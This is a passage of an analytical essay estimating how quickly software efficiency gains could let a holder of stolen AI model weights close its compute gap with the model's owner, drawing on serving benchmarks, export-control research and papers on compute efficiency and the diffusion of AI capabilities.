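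A restriction in November is better evidence, because DeepSeek itself gave limited capacity as the reason. It stopped supporting long conversations inactive for more than seven days, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) and CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026). It also reduced how much text users could enter at once. Both limits would save prefill work, the first because DeepSeek would not have to rebuild the caches of old conversations.

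Low prices probably explain part of these shortages. DeepSeek's app has been free, and Zhipu has since raised the monthly price of its Pro coding plan from 149 yuan ($22) to 538 yuan (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). If many customers will pay 538 yuan, the old price would have attracted more than Zhipu could serve. But the higher price may itself be a result of scarcity, since a company short of chips can charge more instead of turning customers away. Zhipu added chips and raised prices within a few months, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

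A lack of money could also contribute to China's compute shortages. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips. Anthropic says that Chinese developers also lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. If so, some shortages would continue without export controls. Supply was also tight in the United States, where Nvidia could barely meet demand when McGuire wrote.

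These shortages affect services with millions of users, but an organization with a smaller task might not notice them. To run 100,000 agents on DeepSeek-R1 with H20s, the intelligence agency would need at most about a third as many chips as Zhipu alone was adding this summer.

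## How fast efficiency gains erode the hardware advantage

Each efficiency gain lets the same chips do more work, which brings a holder of stolen weights closer to completing any fixed amount of work. It doesn't help the holder do more work than the weights' owner if the owner can use the same gains. Even a fixed goal can still be out of reach, because each chip has a maximum speed at which it can run a particular model. Ant Group's H20s already run DeepSeek-R1 at more than a third of that limit, so further gains can't triple their speed on that model.

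### Combining the savings

Three numbers determine how much work a stock of chips can do:

> tasks per day = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per task

Most techniques for cheaper serving raise the number of tokens per chip, but their best results can't simply be multiplied together. Each technique relieves a particular bottleneck and does nothing for an operator whose bottleneck is somewhere else. Multiplying a fourfold reduction in the weights, an eightfold reduction in the cache, a doubling from speculative decoding and another from removing half the experts gives 128-fold, which can overstate the combined gain.

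The table shows ideal decode speeds in tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen H20s. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout, speculative decoding with four guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, and sparse attention to 2,048 earlier tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2. It leaves out drafting, communication between chips and the indexer that selects the tokens.

| Changes to the released model | Sessions of 8,192 tokens | Sessions of 100,000 tokens |
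|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 170 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,300 | 170 |
| Speculative decoding | 900 | 110 |
| Sparse attention | 2,700 | 710 |
| Sparse attention and 4-bit weights | 2,700 | 1,900 |
| Sparse attention and speculative decoding | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| All three | 1,800 | 1,800 |

In short sessions, arithmetic limits the H20 from the start, so only sparse attention helps, and it doubles the output. In long sessions, 4-bit weights don't help on their own, but they bring a 2.7-fold gain once the model has sparse attention, because most of each step then goes to reading weights and smaller weights also leave room for more sessions. Speculative decoding then brings almost the same gain, but both methods use the same idle arithmetic circuits, so combining them is no better than using either one. If speculative decoding made one guess instead of four, all three changes together would reach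 about 2,400.

The best combination of two changes raises output in long sessions 11-fold. Adding the 4 milliseconds of communication delay per step that Liu calculated for sixteen H20s cuts the gain to about sevenfold, and the indexer would reduce it further. Long sessions are realistic for agents. In SemiAnalysis' coding benchmark, which replays real Claude Code and Codex sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens.

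The intelligence agency could therefore probably get the fivefold gain it needs if its agents have long sessions and its model has DeepSeek-V3's design. It would have to retrain the model for sparse attention, which might occupy a thousand H20s for six weeks. Most of the gain would come from agents running faster, since the number of sessions that sixteen chips can hold would rise only from 123 to 170. The agency still couldn't run 100,000 agents at once, but its 20,000 could do as much work. If the sessions were short, the gain would be only twofold.

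All of this assumes that the owner had not already made the same changes. DeepSeek added sparse attention itself, so someone who took DeepSeek-V3.2 would start from the table's fourth row. They could still gain from 4-bit weights in long sessions, but not in short ones. If the stolen model also had 4-bit weights, they could save almost nothing more.

The gains also depend on how fast each answer has to be generated. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Many published improvements apply at the fast end of that range. When Nvidia added speculative decoding to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each chip's output tripled at 100 tokens per second per user. An operator that runs full batches at low speed per user should expect much smaller gains.

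### How long it takes to match today's owner

Suppose the owner's side has G times as much compute as the holder, and the holder's output per chip grows by a factor of r each year. If the holder's stock of chips stays the same, it matches the owner's present output after:

> years = ln(G) ÷ ln(r)

The next table uses gaps of 6, 12 and 17, which are among Rhodium Group's estimates for the United States and China. Anthropic cites a study that puts the gap at about 11 if the United States tightens its controls.

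| Yearly gain in output per chip | 6-fold gap | 12-fold gap | 17-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (slow software progress) | 6.8 years | 9.5 years | 10.8 years |
| 1.5-fold (typical software progress) | 4.4 years | 6.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 3-fold (all algorithmic progress) | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 13-fold (fall in the price of a given score) | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

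Only the first two rows apply to someone who keeps the same model. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold rate includes gains from new and better models, and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold rate also includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. At the rate for a fixed model, a thief would take about six years to catch up, compared with one year if it benefited from the whole fall in AI prices.

Older tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20, support a yearly rate of around 1.5. Nvidia reported in April 2025 that software had raised the H100's output on Llama 2 70B up to 1.5-fold in a year. Hopper's offline output on GPT-J, an older model, had risen 2.9-fold since MLPerf introduced that test. Hopper was three years old by then, so output had grown at least 1.4-fold a year.

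Such gains can't continue indefinitely, although the formula assumes they do. Ant Group got up to 714 tokens per second from an H20 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the chip's arithmetic speed limits output to about 2,000 tokens per second, or 2,700 with sparse attention. Perfect software could therefore raise Ant Group's output 3.7-fold, which would take a little over three years at 1.5-fold a year. Making up for a 12-fold gap would require about 8,600 tokens per second from each chip, which no software could achieve with that model. The table's six-year estimate is therefore too optimistic for an operator as good as Ant Group. The holder would need more chips or a model that does less arithmetic per token.

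More chips would help close the gap much faster. If the holder's stock doubled every year while software improved 1.5-fold a year, its output would triple every year, and it could close a 12-fold gap in 2.3 years. Retrofits can also narrow the gap at the start. A sevenfold gain, as in the long sessions above, would reduce a 12-fold gap to 1.7-fold, which software improvements could close in about 16 months. A twofold gain would leave a sixfold gap, which would take more than four years to close, if software could improve that much at all.

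### Why shared gains leave the ratio unchanged

In the meantime, the owner's output grows too. Its lead at any moment is:

> owner's tasks ÷ holder's tasks = compute gap × (owner's tokens per unit of compute ÷ holder's) × (holder's tokens per task ÷ owner's)

If both sides run the same model equally well, the last two factors are 1 and the lead equals the compute gap. A new technique that doubles output on both sides does not change the lead. The table shows the agency's 20,000 agents and an owner with 12 times as many, both growing 1.5-fold a year from efficiency gains. It leaves out the limit on software gains.

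| Years from now | Holder's agents | Owner's agents | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 240,000 | 12 | 220,000 |
| 2 | 45,000 | 540,000 | 12 | 495,000 |
| 4 | 101,000 | 1.2 million | 12 | 1.1 million |
| 6 | 228,000 | 2.7 million | 12 | 2.5 million |

After four years the agency has the 100,000 agents it wanted. After about six it has as many as the owner has now, but by then the owner has 2.7 million. Both sides of the debate can cite this table, because efficiency gives the agency everything it planned for without reducing the owner's lead.

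Owners are also buying chips quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers training as well as serving, but if an owner's compute grew fourfold a year and the holder's only doubled, the ratio between them would double every year, whatever happened to efficiency.

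The holder falls behind even faster if it tries to keep up with the owner's newest models, because the cost of running the best model rose quickly up to late 2025.

### What makes the gains unequal

Efficiency gains change the hardware advantage only if one side benefits more than the other. Secrecy usually favors the model's owner, because large developers employ many of the best researchers and don't have to publish what they find. A thief might copy some of these techniques along with the weights, but would miss later improvements without stealing again. Published techniques, including most of DeepSeek's, help everyone.

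Some efficiency gains also depend on the chip, such as those from 4-bit arithmetic, and software for new chips has more room to improve. If one side had GB300s and the other had Hopper chips whose software had stopped improving, the 1.68-fold gain that Nvidia reported for DeepSeek-R1 would have raised the first side's lead in output from 12-fold to 20-fold in six months, without either side buying more chips.

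A shortage of chips gives developers more reason to economize. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, compared with about 31 million on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's success under this constraint to latent attention, mixture of experts and low-precision training. The first two also made the model cheaper to serve. Anthropic argues, however, that Chinese developers' innovations have not been enough to overcome their lack of compute. Both claims can be true, because DeepSeek can be unusually efficient and still run out of capacity.

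The holder can also accept slower service than paying customers would. In SemiAnalysis' test, a chip produced 30 times as many tokens at the slowest serving speed as at the fastest. If an owner with 12 times as many chips served everyone at the fastest speed, a holder running everything at the slowest would produce 2.5 times as many tokens. However, no large developer serves all its users that fast, and one that needed more output could slow down. The owner also has to set chips aside to train its next model, while a holder content with its stolen copy can use all its chips to run it.

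The ratio also shrinks if the owner runs out of useful work. Suppose the owner in the last table had useful work for only 300,000 agents. Its lead in useful work would fall from 12-fold to 6.7-fold after two years, threefold after four and 1.3-fold after six. Running out of work is plausible for a narrow job such as checking one company's software. There is no sign of it for AI as a whole, since the leading developers' spending on compute is still growing three- or fourfold a year.

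### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling training costs. The first, the access effect, is that more people can reach a given level of performance as the cost of reaching it falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that the same money buys better performance over time, so those who spend the most reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

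The paper's basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. The last assumption fails when someone steals a model, because the thief gets its performance without paying for the training. But the two effects also apply to serving. Each year, a given amount of work takes fewer chips and a given stock of chips does more work, for both the owner and the thief.

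Pilz and colleagues describe two situations with opposite effects on a leader's advantage. When a task has a performance ceiling, leaders gain little from further improvement and others catch up. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model is hardly worth more. In zero-sum competition, such as automated trading or a lawsuit, success depends on outperforming an opponent, and a small lead can be worth a lot. Better efficiency will eventually let an agency finish translating its archive, but an agency that wants to break into networks whose defenders also use AI still has to outperform those defenders.

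Pilz and colleagues add that leaders near a performance ceiling could still defend themselves by running more copies of a model, or faster ones. This argument applies especially well when model weights are stolen, because both sides then have equally good models and differ only in how much they can run them.

Suppose the owner and the thief search the same software for security holes, and the owner runs 12 times as many copies and immediately fixes whatever it finds first. If every copy is equally likely to find a given hole first, the thief beats the owner to it 1 time in 13. If both sides become three times as efficient, they find holes three times as fast, but the thief's share stays the same. The thief would find about 77 out of 1,000 holes first, and an attacker may need only one. Pilz and colleagues warn that some technologies favor attackers so much that even a large advantage in scale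 doesn't protect the defender.

In their research summary *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments may sometimes want to "buy time", for example by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, doubling the hardware gap delays the holder by ln(2) ÷ ln(r) years, whatever the gap's original size. The delay is 20 months at 1.5-fold a year, about 8 months at threefold and about 3 months at 13-fold. Controls therefore delay someone limited to one model and one set of chips much longer than someone who can switch to every cheaper model that appears.

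### Does efficiency replace chips?

When the amount of work is fixed, more efficient software can substitute for chips. If software doubles the output of 10,000 chips, they do the work of 20,000, and an agency that needed 20,000 no longer has to smuggle in the other 10,000. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". The multiplier part follows from the formula for tasks per day. The claim that they are not a substitute holds for the contest between countries that Anthropic's paper is about, because both sides can multiply their compute.

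The other part of the claim is that finding improvements takes compute. To study this, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes improvements that help at any scale from those that mainly help models trained with a lot of compute. According to Josephson, who worked on the study, the team added well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to perform as well without them. Three improvements that work at any scale had the same combined effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. The literature suggests that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has the same effect as using 10 to 50 times as much, but only in large models.

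Multi-query attention, a serving technique, is one of the improvements that depend on scale. It has all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value was not obvious. Someone experimenting only with small models could easily dismiss it. But a thief with frontier weights can test ideas on a large model, and many serving techniques need little or no training, so the disadvantage is probably smaller for serving than for training.

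Josephson concludes that export controls will slow the discovery of major improvements but probably won't stop progress. The evidence is thin because the experiments measured only how well a very small model predicted text and left out techniques that improve results by using more compute at inference. Almost all the large gains that depended on scale came from the transformer and its derivatives. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Needing that much compute would be a serious obstacle for a university but not for an agency with thousands of H20s.

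Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound as AI models do more of the research on their successors. Tadepalli's model of AI research gives a way to estimate how much a chip advantage is worth there. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do a share a of them, and the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. With X AI researchers and L human ones, total research is:

> research = [a^(1/s) × X^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)^(1/s) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

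The constant s measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. When a is so high that the AI researchers would be spread too thinly, people also work on the automated tasks, and the total is L + X. Suppose two sides have the same model and the same number of human researchers, but the holder can run 10 AI researchers for each human and the owner can run 120.

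| Share of research tasks AI can do | Owner's research output compared with the holder's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 7 times |
| 99% | 11 times |

While people still have to do half the tasks, 12 times the chips produce only 30% more research, because both sides have more AI researchers than they can use well. As automation nears completion, the research advantage approaches the chip advantage. This supports Anthropic's view that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research. The table understates the advantage of the side with more chips, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run their experiments.

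Whether a research lead would keep compounding is much less certain. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by slightly more than two, which would be just enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The 95% interval includes values well below that threshold, and progress would slow down if the true value were one of them.

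### Do cheaper models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will approach the best ones even if the leaders keep spending more. They start from an estimate of how a model's error in predicting text (the loss) falls with its training compute C:

> loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, so each doubling of compute lowers it by less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold.

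By their formula, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader by then spends over $300 million. They conclude that restricting compute, as US export controls do, may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, suggests that governments may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

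A small difference in loss can still matter a lot on long tasks, where an agent may need to get hundreds of steps right. Gundlach and colleagues show this by requiring several correct answers in a row, which makes the leader's advantage last longer. If one model gets each step right 80% of the time and another 70%, they complete five steps 33% and 17% of the time. The better model is then almost twice as likely to succeed, compared with one-seventh more likely on a single step.

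*Meek Models* also considers people who only want to run a model. It assumes they have a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens and, based on price trends, that the size of model they can afford grows ninefold a year. Since a model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, they can soon afford to run the best model available.

This result depends on the ninefold rate, which includes gains from cheaper chips and new models. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so by the paper's rule their size grows about 2.2-fold a year. Someone who keeps the same chips and relies on software gains of 1.5-fold a year would fall further behind each year.

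The empirical support is also limited. On one benchmark, the gap between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly, but the data were sparse. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because these models can acquire skills beyond imitating human text. They also accept that a small difference can decide who wins in adversarial settings.

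A thief who steals a model's weights immediately has a model as good as the owner's, so the thief's main problem is running enough copies of it. *Meek Models* doesn't address how many copies each side can run. Even if every model became equally good, an owner with 12 times the thief's compute could do 12 times as much work.

If cheap models catch up, someone with a fixed goal may not need to steal anything. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. An agency that doesn't need the best model could wait a year, download one of these and run many copies on the chips it already has. The wait could be longer for a model that works reliably for hours, because those benchmarks mostly measure short answers.
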